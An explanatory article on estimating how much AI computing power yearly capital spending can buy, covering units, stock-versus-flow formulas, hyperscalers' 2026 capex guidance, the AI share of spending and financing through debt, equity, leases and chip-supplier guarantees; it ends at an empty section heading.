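# Capex-limited AI compute: estimating how much computing power the available investment can buy each year

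## What a capex-limited compute ceiling is

The capex-limited compute ceiling is the largest amount of AI computing power that a given investment could buy if money were the only constraint. Forecasters use it to judge how fast the world's AI hardware can grow. They can also reverse the calculation to find how much capital a forecast of AI growth depends on. The calculation is a single division, and most errors come from the units of its inputs.

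### What the money buys

"Compute" means the computational resources that AI systems use. Developers need it to train a model on large amounts of data, and again each time the trained model responds to a request, which is called inference. Both run on accelerators, chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives as examples Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Epoch AI is a research organisation, and many outside estimates of compute use its public databases of AI chips and data centres.

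An accelerator depends on a large installation around it. It sits in a server with ordinary processors, memory and network links, and the servers are mounted in racks. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one common Nvidia rack holds 72 accelerators in a cabinet a little over two metres tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data centre that does no AI work. Removing the heat this produces requires liquid cooling inside the building and chillers or cooling towers outside. The site also needs a large grid connection or its own power plant, and usually backup generators.

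Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as AI servers, networks, buildings and power equipment. Electricity bills and salaries are running costs, not capex. The unit cost of compute is all the capex needed to put one unit of compute into service. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database counts computing hardware, mechanical and electrical equipment, the building, construction labour and land, with computing hardware making up about two thirds of the total. Dividing a budget by the price of the chips alone therefore overestimates how much compute it can buy.

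Investment can limit compute because buyers pay for these assets before the assets earn anything. The lead time is the delay between committing money and having compute in service. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, usually Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which own the biggest data centres. They pay mostly out of operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment. What remains after cash capex is free cash flow. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI computing power, rely more on borrowing, as do the projects built for AI developers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes developers planning deployments that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits, so whether the deployments go ahead depends on lenders and shareholders.

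Sources disagree about whether money is the limit. The Information, a technology news outlet, has described capital as "emerging as the primary bottleneck". Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt raised for the build-out of one developer, Anthropic, and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term. Settling the question requires calculating the capital ceiling and comparing it with the other ceilings.

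### Two measures of compute

An H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one Nvidia H100, a chip that began shipping in late 2022. A chip with 2.5 times that performance counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The unit lets analysts add up the compute of chips from different makers and years.

The peak rate depends on the number format, since chips work faster on numbers stored in 8 bits than on more precise numbers stored in 16. Unless labeled otherwise, H100-equivalents are measured by peak dense 16-bit operations per second. This definition comes from *Supply Capacity Model* (2026), an openly published model of global AI compute credited to an automated analysis pipeline. "Dense" means the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's data sheets normally list a figure twice as high, which assumes the chip can skip many zeros.

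Epoch AI uses 8-bit operations instead, and its data centre methodology divides a chip's dense 8-bit rate by the H100's, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The H100's 8-bit rate is double its 16-bit rate, so the two conventions give different counts only for chips with a different ratio. The Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, has a reported rate of 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database converts to 0.26 H100-equivalents. Using the 16-bit figure in other reports, 345 trillion, would give about 0.35.

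Both conventions measure hardware by its rated performance, but useful output also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in one year, capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks) grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents remain the practical unit for a capital ceiling because price and sales data are available for chips, but doubling H100-equivalents does not necessarily double the AI work done.

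The other measure is the gigawatt of server power, the electrical capacity that serves the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Published power figures refer to different levels of a data centre, and Epoch AI gives the ratios between them, based largely on Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load. Servers draw 1.53 times the power of their accelerators. All the IT equipment, including the switches that connect servers, draws 1.14 times the power of the servers, and the whole facility draws 1.4 times the power of the IT equipment. A site with one gigawatt of facility power therefore has about 0.63 gigawatts of server power, of which about 0.41 gigawatts goes to accelerators.

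The same ratios apply to costs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a typical data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and Epoch AI's methodology puts it at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. These are nearly the same estimate, since dividing 44 by 1.14, the ratio of IT power to server power, gives 38.6. The cost per gigawatt of facility power is about $30 billion. An analyst who applies the facility figure to server power will overstate what a budget buys by almost half.

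A gigawatt of newer chips supplies more compute than a gigawatt of older ones because each generation does more operations per watt. Suppose an old chip needs one kilowatt of server power and delivers one H100-equivalent, while a new chip needs two kilowatts and delivers four. A gigawatt then runs either a million old chips, which supply one million H100-equivalents, or half a million new ones, which supply two million. In practice, energy efficiency has doubled about every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

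Data on the largest single sites fit that pace. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months. These rates imply about 43% more compute per watt each year. This is weak confirmation, though, because Epoch AI usually infers a site's compute from its power and the likely type of chip.

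Gigawatts are useful for questions about electricity and buildings, but H100-equivalents are a better measure of how much the hardware can compute. Converting between the two requires knowing which chips the power runs.

### From a budget to a stock of compute

The basic formula gives the compute that a year's money can add:

compute added = (AI share × budget) ÷ unit cost

The budget is the total capex of the companies in question. The AI share is the fraction of that budget that goes to AI infrastructure, since they also buy ordinary cloud servers, offices and warehouses. The result is in gigawatts if the unit cost is in dollars per gigawatt of server power, or in H100-equivalents if it is in dollars per H100-equivalent.

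What this gives is a flow, the compute added in one year. The stock is everything in service at a given moment, and it equals the sum of past additions that are still running:

stock in year t = additions in year t + additions in year t−1 + … + additions in year t−L+1

L is the useful life, the number of years a piece of equipment stays worth running. It can differ from the equipment's depreciation period in the accounts. For simplicity, the formula counts all of a year's purchases as retired after L years, whereas a fuller model would retire them gradually.

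Confusing the flow with the stock produces large errors. Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks sold more than 10 million H100-equivalents (8-bit) in 2025 and about 20 million in total up to that point, so mistaking one for the other would make a forecast wrong by about a factor of two. Both figures count chips sold, and fewer are in service because some recent purchases are still waiting for a data centre and some old chips have failed or been switched off.

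The effect of useful life on the stock depends on how fast additions grow. If additions multiply by a factor g every year and equipment lasts L years, the stock equals the latest year's additions times (1 − g⁻ᴸ) ÷ (1 − g⁻¹). Epoch AI finds that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a useful life of three years gives a stock of 1.56 times the latest additions, and a life of six years gives 1.66 times, only 6% more, because old equipment is a small share of the total. If additions grew by 20% a year, the same change in useful life would raise the stock by 58%. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years but leaves retirements out of its sales totals for simplicity. The resulting error is small during a boom but would become considerable after it ended.

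### The lowest ceiling decides

Capital is only one of the things a data centre needs. Chip makers can produce a certain number of accelerators, utilities and power plants can supply a certain number of gigawatts, and builders can finish a certain amount of floor space. Each of these sets its own ceiling, and the compute actually available is the lowest:

available compute = minimum of (capital ceiling, chip ceiling, power ceiling, data centre ceiling)

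The lowest ceiling limits how much compute is usable each year. *Supply Capacity Model* applies this rule year by year. In its sensitivity tests, doubling the base-case capex raises usable compute in 2040 only about 1.4-fold, because chips become the lower ceiling by then. Doubling data-centre power capacity changes almost nothing, because power is never scarce in that scenario.

The four ceilings can be compared only if they use the same unit and all measure either a total stock or a yearly addition. A national figure for data centre power measures a stock, while a year's budget buys an addition, so the year's purchases must first be added to the surviving stock.

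The rule also applies to amounts, and applying it to growth rates can mislead. An online teaching calculator from Stanford sets the growth of supply equal to the slowest growth rate among chips, memory bandwidth, energy and networks. With its default settings, energy is the bottleneck, growing 15% a year while chip production grows 45%. This method is right only if there is no spare energy capacity at the start. A region with power for ten times the chips it owns could expand its chips by 45% a year for about ten years before power growing at 15% limited it. According to its notes, the calculator is a "pedagogical toy" and its factors are not independent, since more chips need more energy. The ceilings also affect each other through prices, because a shortage of chips can raise their price and so lower the capital ceiling.

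### From a target back to the money

Turning the formula round gives the required capex, the capital that a scenario needs in order to reach its stated amount of compute:

required capex = (target stock − stock still in service from earlier years) × unit cost

Without the subtraction, multiplying the target by the unit cost would include the cost of equipment that its owners have already bought. Retired equipment needs replacing, so a shorter useful life increases the required spending. Goldman Sachs lists the useful life of chips among the most critical assumptions behind its own estimate of this kind, about $7.6 trillion for AI between 2026 and 2031.

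The coverage ratio is the capital available divided by the capex required. If it is below 1, the scenario is not funded. The capital available includes only the AI part of the budget, because using total capex would make almost any scenario look better funded than it is.

### A small example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies invest $200 billion in a year and devote 60% of it, or $120 billion, to AI. Each gigawatt of server power costs $30 billion to put into service and holds a million H100-equivalents of new chips, so each H100-equivalent costs $30,000. The companies can therefore buy 4 gigawatts that year, or 4 million H100-equivalents.

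The year begins with 7 gigawatts in service, of which 1 gigawatt retires. The remaining 6 gigawatts use older chips with half as much compute per gigawatt as the new ones, so they provide 3 million H100-equivalents. If all the money is spent, the stock at the end of the year would be 10 gigawatts and 7 million H100-equivalents. New equipment would make up 40% of the power and 57% of the compute.

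Chip makers, builders and utilities have limits of their own:

| Ceiling | Server power it allows in new equipment | Stock at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 GW | 8 million H100-equivalents |
| Data centres | 4.5 GW | 7.5 million |
| Capital | 4 GW | 7 million |
| Power | 3 GW | 6 million |

Power is the binding limit because companies can put only 3 gigawatts into service that year. This costs $90 billion. They cannot use the other $30 billion to add compute that year, and a larger budget would not add any either.

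Now suppose a forecaster assumes the same world will have 9 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. Since 3 million are still in service from earlier years, companies must add 6 million, which requires $180 billion of capex at $30,000 each. Only $120 billion is available, so the coverage ratio is 0.67. That pays for 4 million of the 6 million additions and brings the stock to 7 million, 78% of the forecast.

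Full coverage would take a total budget of $300 billion, an AI share of 90%, or a cost of $20,000 per H100-equivalent. Even then, the stock could not exceed 6 million until the utilities could connect more than 3 gigawatts.

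## Counting the capital available in a year

The budget in the formula starts from company accounts. Each quarter, a listed company reports how much it spent on property and equipment, and its finance chief usually gives investors guidance, a forecast of capex for the year. For the current year, an analyst can add the spending already reported to the guidance for the remaining quarters. For the following year, companies tend to say only whether capex will rise or fall, so the analyst has to assume a growth rate.

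Deciding what to count is harder than adding up the companies' spending, because the treatment of leases, ordinary cloud servers and rented capacity can change the total by hundreds of billions of dollars.

### What the largest spenders have reported

Capex guidance for calendar year 2026 from Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose from a total of about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion at the end of October. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of cloud companies' spending, puts the four companies' combined capex for the third quarter at over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier.

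| Company | 2026 guidance ($bn) | Spent July–September ($bn) | Left for October–December ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 220 | 78.7 | about 41 |
| Alphabet | 195–205 | 51.4 | 63–73 |
| Meta | 135–145 | 34.9 | 49–59 |
| Microsoft | about 170 | 45.2 | about 52 |
| Total | 720–740 | 210 | 205–225 |

The last column is each company's guidance minus what it had spent by the end of September, which gives a quick check on whether the guidance is believable. Microsoft's is easy to believe, because *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company expects to spend more than $50 billion in the quarter. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) lists the capex from Alphabet's earnings release as $35.7 billion, $44.9 billion and $51.4 billion in the first three quarters, so the fourth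 quarter would have to be 23–42% larger than the third. Meta would need an increase of 41–70%. Either company could miss its range simply because equipment arrives in January instead of December.

Amazon's remainder looks too low, since it implies that spending will halve. (Amazon's nine-month spending here is Fitzgerald's total of just over $515 billion minus the other three companies' spending.) The likely cause is that Amazon's guidance is for cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figures for the company include finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat as purchases. If Amazon's spending including these leases stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total about $258 billion for the year, and the four companies together would spend roughly $760–780 billion. The headline range of $720–740 billion therefore mixes two measures.

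The companies have given only qualitative guidance for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft forecasts faster spending in the first half of that calendar year as delayed capacity arrives and it buys more processors, according to AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely, 37% more than the midpoint of the 2026 guidance.

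### Why published totals differ

TrendForce, a market research firm based in Taiwan, gives a much larger figure. On 14 October it forecast capex of $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, and a further 60% rise to over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). It had previously projected 50% growth for 2027.

Most of the difference comes from the list of companies. TrendForce counts nine: the four above, Oracle, and the Chinese firms ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. If TrendForce measured the big four's spending the same way their guidance does, the other five would account for $217–237 billion. That figure would be lower if TrendForce includes leases that Amazon's guidance leaves out.

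Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* falls in between, with $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027. It does not list the companies it includes, so the growth rate of about 42% is useful, but treating the total as a budget is risky because nobody can tell what to add or subtract.

The Chinese firms belong in an estimate of the world's compute, but not in an estimate of what American AI developers can use. Even a world total should list them separately, because they buy some of their chips from domestic makers such as Cambricon and may get a different amount of compute per dollar.

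Fiscal years cause another discrepancy. Microsoft's runs from July to June, and S&P Global (2026) gives its capex for fiscal 2026, including leases, as $145.3 billion. For calendar 2026, Microsoft expects about $170 billion. The second figure is 17% higher because it covers a period six months later and spending was rising fast. Oracle's fiscal year ends in May and Alibaba's in March, so a table of "2026 capex" copied from annual reports can combine spending from early 2025 with spending from late 2026. Rebuilding each calendar year from quarterly reports corrects for this.

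### Cash capex and leases

Companies often rent data centres for a decade or more. Under US accounting rules, a lease that covers most of an asset's life is generally a finance lease, which the company records much like a purchase on credit. Many companies include the full value in capex when the lease begins, although they pay it over many years. A shorter lease is usually an operating lease, which companies record as rent and leave out of capex.

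An accounting change lowered Microsoft's 2026 capital spending guidance by about $15 billion. In April, the company expected to spend $190 billion in the calendar year, about $25 billion of it due to higher prices for memory chips and other components (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On its July earnings call, Microsoft said it would extend the estimated life of its data centres and offices from 15 to 25 years (Microsoft, 2026). A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so more of the company's future leases will count as operating leases. Microsoft lowered its guidance to about $175 billion for this reason alone and told investors that its investment plans were otherwise unchanged.

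Microsoft's October figure of $170 billion is 11% lower than its April figure, but three quarters of the difference comes from relabelling leases, not from a cut in its plans. The October figure also reflects a real change, because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

From July to September, Microsoft's capex was $45.2 billion, including $7.4 billion of finance leases. It paid $39.4 billion in cash for property and equipment. The leases and cash payments add up to slightly more than the total, presumably because Microsoft pays for some equipment before or after it records the delivery. In *Microsoft*, techstock01 cites the company's annual report for $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun at the end of June 2026 and will start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033. How much of that counts as capex will depend on how Microsoft classifies each lease.

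Cash capex is the better measure of whether a company can afford its plans. Capex including finance leases better reflects the capacity it gains in a year, but still excludes buildings on operating leases. An analyst can use either measure, provided that they use the same one for every company in the total and that the unit cost covers the same items as the spending. For example, if Microsoft puts its own servers in a building whose cost is not in the budget, dividing that budget by a unit cost that includes buildings will understate the compute it can buy.

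### The share that goes to AI

No large company reports how much of its capex is for AI. The widely used figure of 75% appears in *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026*, a December 2025 post on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Five American companies were expected to spend $600 billion, and the post attributes about $450 billion of that to AI infrastructure and the rest to traditional cloud. Spending has since far exceeded $600 billion, so the percentage needs newer evidence to support it.

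Amazon's accounts put an upper bound on the AI share of capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter out of $78.7 billion for the whole company, or 65%. (Fitzgerald's text puts the share at over 73%, which does not fit those two amounts.) Most of the remainder presumably went to warehouses and delivery for the retail business, and part of AWS's own spending is for ordinary cloud computing. Even if all of AWS's capex and all of the other three companies' capex were for AI, applying the 65% to Amazon's 2026 guidance would give an AI share of 89% for the four companies. A figure of 90% or more is therefore hard to defend unless Amazon's retail business is buying a lot of AI hardware.

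Server sales offer another way to estimate AI capex. TrendForce expects AI server revenue of about $479 billion in 2026 and nearly $920 billion in 2027. Epoch AI puts computing hardware at two-thirds of AI capex, so the 2026 figure implies about $720 billion of AI capex worldwide. That is 75% of TrendForce's total for its nine companies. But other buyers, including neoclouds and governments, purchase some of those servers. If they bought a fifth, the nine companies' AI capex would be 60% of their total.

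This calculation is less independent than it looks, since the server revenue and the capex come from the same forecaster. As an outside comparison, ARPU's *The Moving Finish Line of AI CapEx* reports that Goldman Sachs projects $765 billion of AI infrastructure spending in 2026. The two estimates are within 7% of each other, although Goldman may define "AI infrastructure" differently.

The share is probably rising. TrendForce expects AI servers to make up about 81% of all server revenue in 2027. A rough figure for 2026 is 72%, found by dividing TrendForce's $479 billion for AI servers by four times the second-quarter server revenue reported by IDC, another research firm. The share would also rise if AI accounted for most of the growth in capex. For example, if total capex grew by half from $957 billion in 2026 while the 30% spent on other things stayed flat in dollars, the AI share would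 climb from 70% to 80% in one year.

Some spending is hard to classify as AI or non-AI. Microsoft describes its processor purchases as serving customers who combine AI and non-AI infrastructure, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that ordinary processors matter as much as accelerators for running AI agents. Amazon reports that customers who invest in AI also use more of its standard computing and storage. An analyst who counts all of this spending as AI will get a higher AI share, but must then use a cost per unit of computing power that includes the extra processors and storage.

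### Servers and buildings

Within the AI budget, only the money for computing equipment buys compute directly. Alphabet, which gives the clearest split, put about 65% of its third-quarter investment in technical infrastructure into servers and networking equipment and 35% into data centres. It generally depreciates the servers and networking equipment over six years, and the components of data centres over seven to 40 years.

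S&P Global (2026) describes Alphabet's plan for the year, as it stood three months earlier, as about 60% for servers and 40% for data centres and networking equipment. The later statement groups networking with servers instead, which could explain the whole five-percentage-point increase in the servers' share.

Microsoft divides its capex by asset lifespan. Short-lived assets, mainly processors, took about two thirds of it from April to June and about three quarters from July to September. Higher memory and storage prices explain part of the increase. The July accounting change probably also contributed, because it removes leased buildings from the long-lived category. The two companies' figures put equipment at between 60% and 75% of spending, a range that includes Epoch AI's figure of two thirds.

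The split between construction and equipment affects the estimate when a company pays for them at different times. A company that is expanding quickly pays for buildings before it can fill them, so buildings take an unusually large part of that year's budget. Dividing the whole budget by the full unit cost then overstates the compute that the year's servers provide. Dividing server spending by the unit cost of servers avoids the problem, but most companies do not publish the split.

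### Other investors and double counting

Hyperscalers' accounts leave out much of the money spent on AI data centres. Neoclouds buy their own accelerators, and governments and state-backed funds pay for sovereign projects, which they often announce as totals spread over several years. Joint ventures can also keep whole sites out of a hyperscaler's capex. Meta owns 20% of two data centre projects expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will lease the finished sites, the one in Texas from 2028 and the one in Louisiana from 2029. Its stake amounts to $8.2 billion, and other investors supply the remaining $32.8 billion. Fitzgerald is unsure whether even Meta's share will appear as capex.

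Simply adding these investors to the hyperscalers would count some equipment twice, because many of them build for the same few customers. Whether that happens depends on the contract:

| Arrangement | In the user's capex | In the owner's capex |
|---|---|---|
| Company buys its own servers | Full cost | The user is the owner |
| Finance lease | Usually the full value, when the lease begins | Full cost |
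| Operating lease or cloud contract | Nothing | Full cost |
| Joint venture | At most the user's stake | Full cost of the project |

Microsoft's October cut is an example. Late deliveries by other companies could lower Microsoft's capex only if it counts some of the capacity it gets from them as capex, presumably through finance leases. If the supplier is a neocloud that also reports buying those servers, adding the two companies' figures counts the servers twice. Alphabet is renting cloud capacity from other companies to make up for its own shortage, but the rent reduces its operating margin, so the capex is most likely only in the suppliers' accounts.

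The safest rule is to count each asset once, in the accounts of whoever pays to build it. This means counting a hyperscaler's cash capex without leases, and counting landlords, neoclouds and joint ventures as separate investors. If those other investors' accounts are unavailable, the alternative is to leave them out and count the hyperscalers' capex including finance leases. This misses capacity on operating leases but counts nothing twice.

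Three other kinds of figure look like extra capital and should stay out of the sum:

- **What AI developers pay for computing.** Anthropic has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, as Herrera reports. That money helps Microsoft recover the cost of servers that are already in somebody's capex.
- **Chips held for sale.** Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, partly because it now sells complete systems built on its TPU chips. They become capex when a customer buys them.
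- **Purchase commitments.** At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. These cover many years and include energy and inventory as well as equipment.

Reliable capex totals for neoclouds and sovereign projects are hard to find, and plans slip. IREN, a neocloud, has moved its target of more than $4 billion in annualised AI cloud revenue into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026). The server estimate helps because it covers every buyer. If AI capex worldwide is about $720 billion in 2026, an AI share of 70% at TrendForce's nine companies leaves about $50 billion for everyone else after removing double counting, and a share of 60% leaves about $145 billion. Server sales alone are not enough to determine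 which pair is right, but they do rule out combining a very high AI share with a very large allowance for other investors.

### Low, central and high budgets

The estimates below are global and cover calendar years. Each starts with the capex of TrendForce's nine companies, takes the share spent on AI, and adds an assumed amount for other investors whose equipment that capex does not already include.

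| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine companies' capex, 2026 | $957bn | $957bn | $957bn |
| AI share | 60% | 70% | 80% |
| Other investors | $50bn | $50bn | $50bn |
| AI budget, 2026 | $625bn | $720bn | $815bn |
| Growth in capex, 2027 | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Nine companies' capex, 2027 | $1,340bn | $1,435bn | $1,530bn |
| AI share | 65% | 75% | 85% |
| Other investors | $75bn | $75bn | $75bn |
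| AI budget, 2027 | $945bn | $1,150bn | $1,375bn |

All three cases use the same capex for 2026 because only one quarter is left to report. The central share of 70% was chosen to match the server estimate, so the agreement between them isn't independent evidence for either. The low and high cases correspond to different splits between servers and buildings. If TrendForce's estimate of AI server revenue is right, servers would make up 77% of AI capex in the low case, close to the highest figure Microsoft has reported, and 59% in the high case, close to the lowest Alphabet has given.

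For 2027, the low case of 40% growth is close to Vanguard's consensus figure and to Fitzgerald's figure of a trillion dollars for the big four. The central case of 50% comes from TrendForce's earlier projection, and the high case comes from its current one. All of these figures depend on the companies being able to finance the increase. AI's share of spending rises by five percentage points in each case. It would rise more if other spending stayed flat, but higher memory prices also make ordinary servers more expensive.

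TrendForce's forecast of $920 billion in AI server revenue for 2027 fits only the high case. If servers account for two thirds of AI capex, the central budget would pay for about $770 billion of them, 60% more than in 2026. TrendForce expects growth of over 90%. If its forecast is right, a budget closer to $1.4 trillion would be a better basis for planning.

The estimate would be smaller if it counted only Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. If their capital spending in 2026 matches the midpoint of their guidance and 70% of it goes to AI, they have about $510 billion for AI that year.

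The AI share creates more uncertainty in the budget than the growth rate does. Raising growth in 2027 from 40% to 60%, with the share held at 75%, adds about $145 billion to the budget, while raising the share from 65% to 85%, with growth held at 50%, adds about $290 billion. Forecasters revise their growth rates every few months, but the commonly used 75% share dates from when they expected 2026 capex to be about $600 billion.

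## How far the budget can grow

Companies have said only that their capex will rise in 2027, so a forecast for later years has to start from where the money would come from. The amount a company can invest in a year is:

capex = operating cash flow + cash taken from reserves + net borrowing + new shares sold − dividends, buybacks and acquisitions

Operating cash flow used to cover nearly all capex at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. FactSet (2026) calculates that these companies added debt equal to 9% of their capex in fiscal 2024 and 32% in the year to mid-2026.

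The formula excludes leases, private credit and guarantees from chip suppliers because they let another company pay for the equipment. These arrangements increase the budgets of neoclouds, landlords and joint ventures instead.

### Operating cash flow against capex

In June 2026, Epoch AI compared the operating cash flow of the same five companies with their cash capex, using their quarterly and annual filings. It fitted an exponential trend to each series from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash capex was growing about 70% a year and operating cash flow about 23%. If both trends continue, capex will overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, when the companies' combined free cash flow will reach zero.

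The date is approximate. Starting the cash flow trend earlier puts the crossing between the second and fourth quarters of 2026. Adjusting for seasonality delays it by about a quarter, since Amazon collects much of its cash before Christmas. Epoch AI describes the trends as simple extrapolations, and they do not account for the possibility that AI investment will itself speed up cash flow growth.

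We can check this against third-quarter results. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) gives free cash flow for four of the five companies. Oracle's latest comparable figure, from The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026), covers the fiscal year to May.

| Company | Crossing projected by Epoch AI | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already past | Capex was 174% of operating cash flow in fiscal 2026 | As projected |
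| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −$33.5bn | As projected |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$9.1bn | Negative since the second quarter of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1bn | A year early |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6bn | Still positive |

Combined capex overtook operating cash flow no later than projected. Free cash flow at the four companies other than Oracle totalled about −$25 billion, according to 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026). Their cash capex rose 108% from a year earlier, faster than Epoch AI's trend, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%, slower than Epoch AI's trend.

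Alphabet accounts for most of the weakness in cash flow. Rijo shows that Alphabet's working capital, the cash tied up in such things as inventory and unpaid customer bills, absorbed $17.4 billion in the quarter, after supplying $3.8 billion a year earlier. The four companies' operating cash flow was roughly $175–180 billion. Without Alphabet's $21.2 billion swing, their cash flow would have grown about 24%, almost exactly on Epoch AI's trend, and the shortfall would have been about $4 billion. Alphabet's free cash flow over the past twelve months is still positive, at $19.7 billion.

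Amazon's shortfall is harder to explain by timing. Amazon (2026) reports operating cash flow of $168.3 billion over twelve months, up 29%, and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, so its capex was about 125% of its operating cash flow. Three months earlier, its twelve-month free cash flow had been −$7.6 billion.

If Epoch AI's trends continued after capex caught up with operating cash flow, that cash flow would cover 72% of capex one year later and 52% after two years. Companies would have to fund the rest from other sources.

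### Reserves, bonds and new shares

Cash reserves are the easiest source to use, but a company can spend them only once. Meta holds more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). That is many times its third-quarter shortfall, but only about seven months of its capex. Companies can also stop buying back their own shares, as Alphabet did in the third quarter. This frees cash every year, but it raises the annual budget only once.

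Bonds are cheaper than new shares. Bank of America puts the after-tax cost of hyperscaler debt at about 5% and the cost of equity at more than 11%, according to *AI狂飙背后的“债务黑洞”*, 许's account of the bank's September 2026 research. The size of a company's debt relative to its earnings limits how much it can borrow. The usual measure divides debt by EBITDA, a company's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. FactSet finds the ratio at around 1 or below for four of the five companies, which together with Oracle, the fifth, owe about $700 billion. When cash is subtracted from debt, the four companies' ratios are well below the 1 to 1.5 at which rating agencies would typically consider a downgrade.

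This room to borrow is also available only once. If a company with EBITDA of $150 billion lets its debt rise from 0.5 to 1 times EBITDA, it gains $75 billion. To hold the ratio at 1 after that, it can increase its debt only as fast as its EBITDA grows. Oracle has much less room. In July, S&P cut its rating to BBB−, one notch above speculative grade, because of rising capex, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers.

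Money raised by selling new shares never has to be repaid, but the sale dilutes existing owners. Alphabet raised $84.75 billion of equity in June, the largest such deal by a listed company, but only $44.75 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex. The remaining $40 billion mainly covers taxes on employees' share awards, which saves Alphabet cash. Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to support future investment, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

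Companies often raise money before they need it. In the third quarter Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of shares, together four and a half times its shortfall. Adding up a year's bond and share sales therefore overstates what the company invests in that year.

### Leases, private credit and supplier guarantees

FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion in lease-related commitments that are not yet on their balance sheets. Much of the landlords' money comes from private credit, loans that investment funds make directly instead of buying traded bonds.

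Borrowers had raised $568 billion of AI-related debt in dollars in 2026 by September, according to Bank of America. Investment-grade bonds supplied $259 billion, and high-yield bonds, which riskier companies issue, supplied $40 billion. Private credit and other direct lending supplied $256 billion, about as much as investment-grade bonds. A budget that included both these loans and the leases that repay them would count the same money twice.

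A lender to a neocloud or an AI developer takes the risk that the customer may stop paying and that the chips may then sell for less than the outstanding loan. A chip supplier can remove much of this risk by guaranteeing the loan or the chips' future value, known as the residual value.

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to buy chips and rents them to an AI developer. Three years later the developer fails, with $5 billion of the loan unpaid, and the chips sell for $2 billion. Without a guarantee, the lender loses the remaining $3 billion. If the chip supplier has fully guaranteed the loan, the supplier pays that amount instead, so the lender can base its interest rate on the supplier's credit rating.

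Broadcom, which designs AI chips with companies such as Google, has done this on a large scale. Its financing platform sold a first package of $35 billion of debt with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone. Broadcom guaranteed $31 billion of senior notes and the residual value of the chips. The guaranteed notes have an A2 rating and pay 5.75% interest, while notes without the guarantee pay 8.5%. On $31 billion, that difference comes to about $850 million a year. The guarantee explains only part of the difference, because the unguaranteed notes also rank behind the guaranteed ones for repayment.

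Nvidia supports some neoclouds through take-or-pay contracts, which guarantee them a minimum revenue for six years even if no one uses the capacity. Lenders can then count on that revenue.

Guarantees cost the supplier nothing at first, but they use up its creditworthiness. Bank of America estimates that Broadcom's exposure to residual values could peak at about $370 billion in mid-2029 if the platform grows to 20 gigawatts. The supplier would probably have to pay while its sales were falling, because weaker demand for AI computing lowers both its sales and the resale value of chips. A budget counts the loan as available money, but not the guarantee.

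### The size of the funding gap

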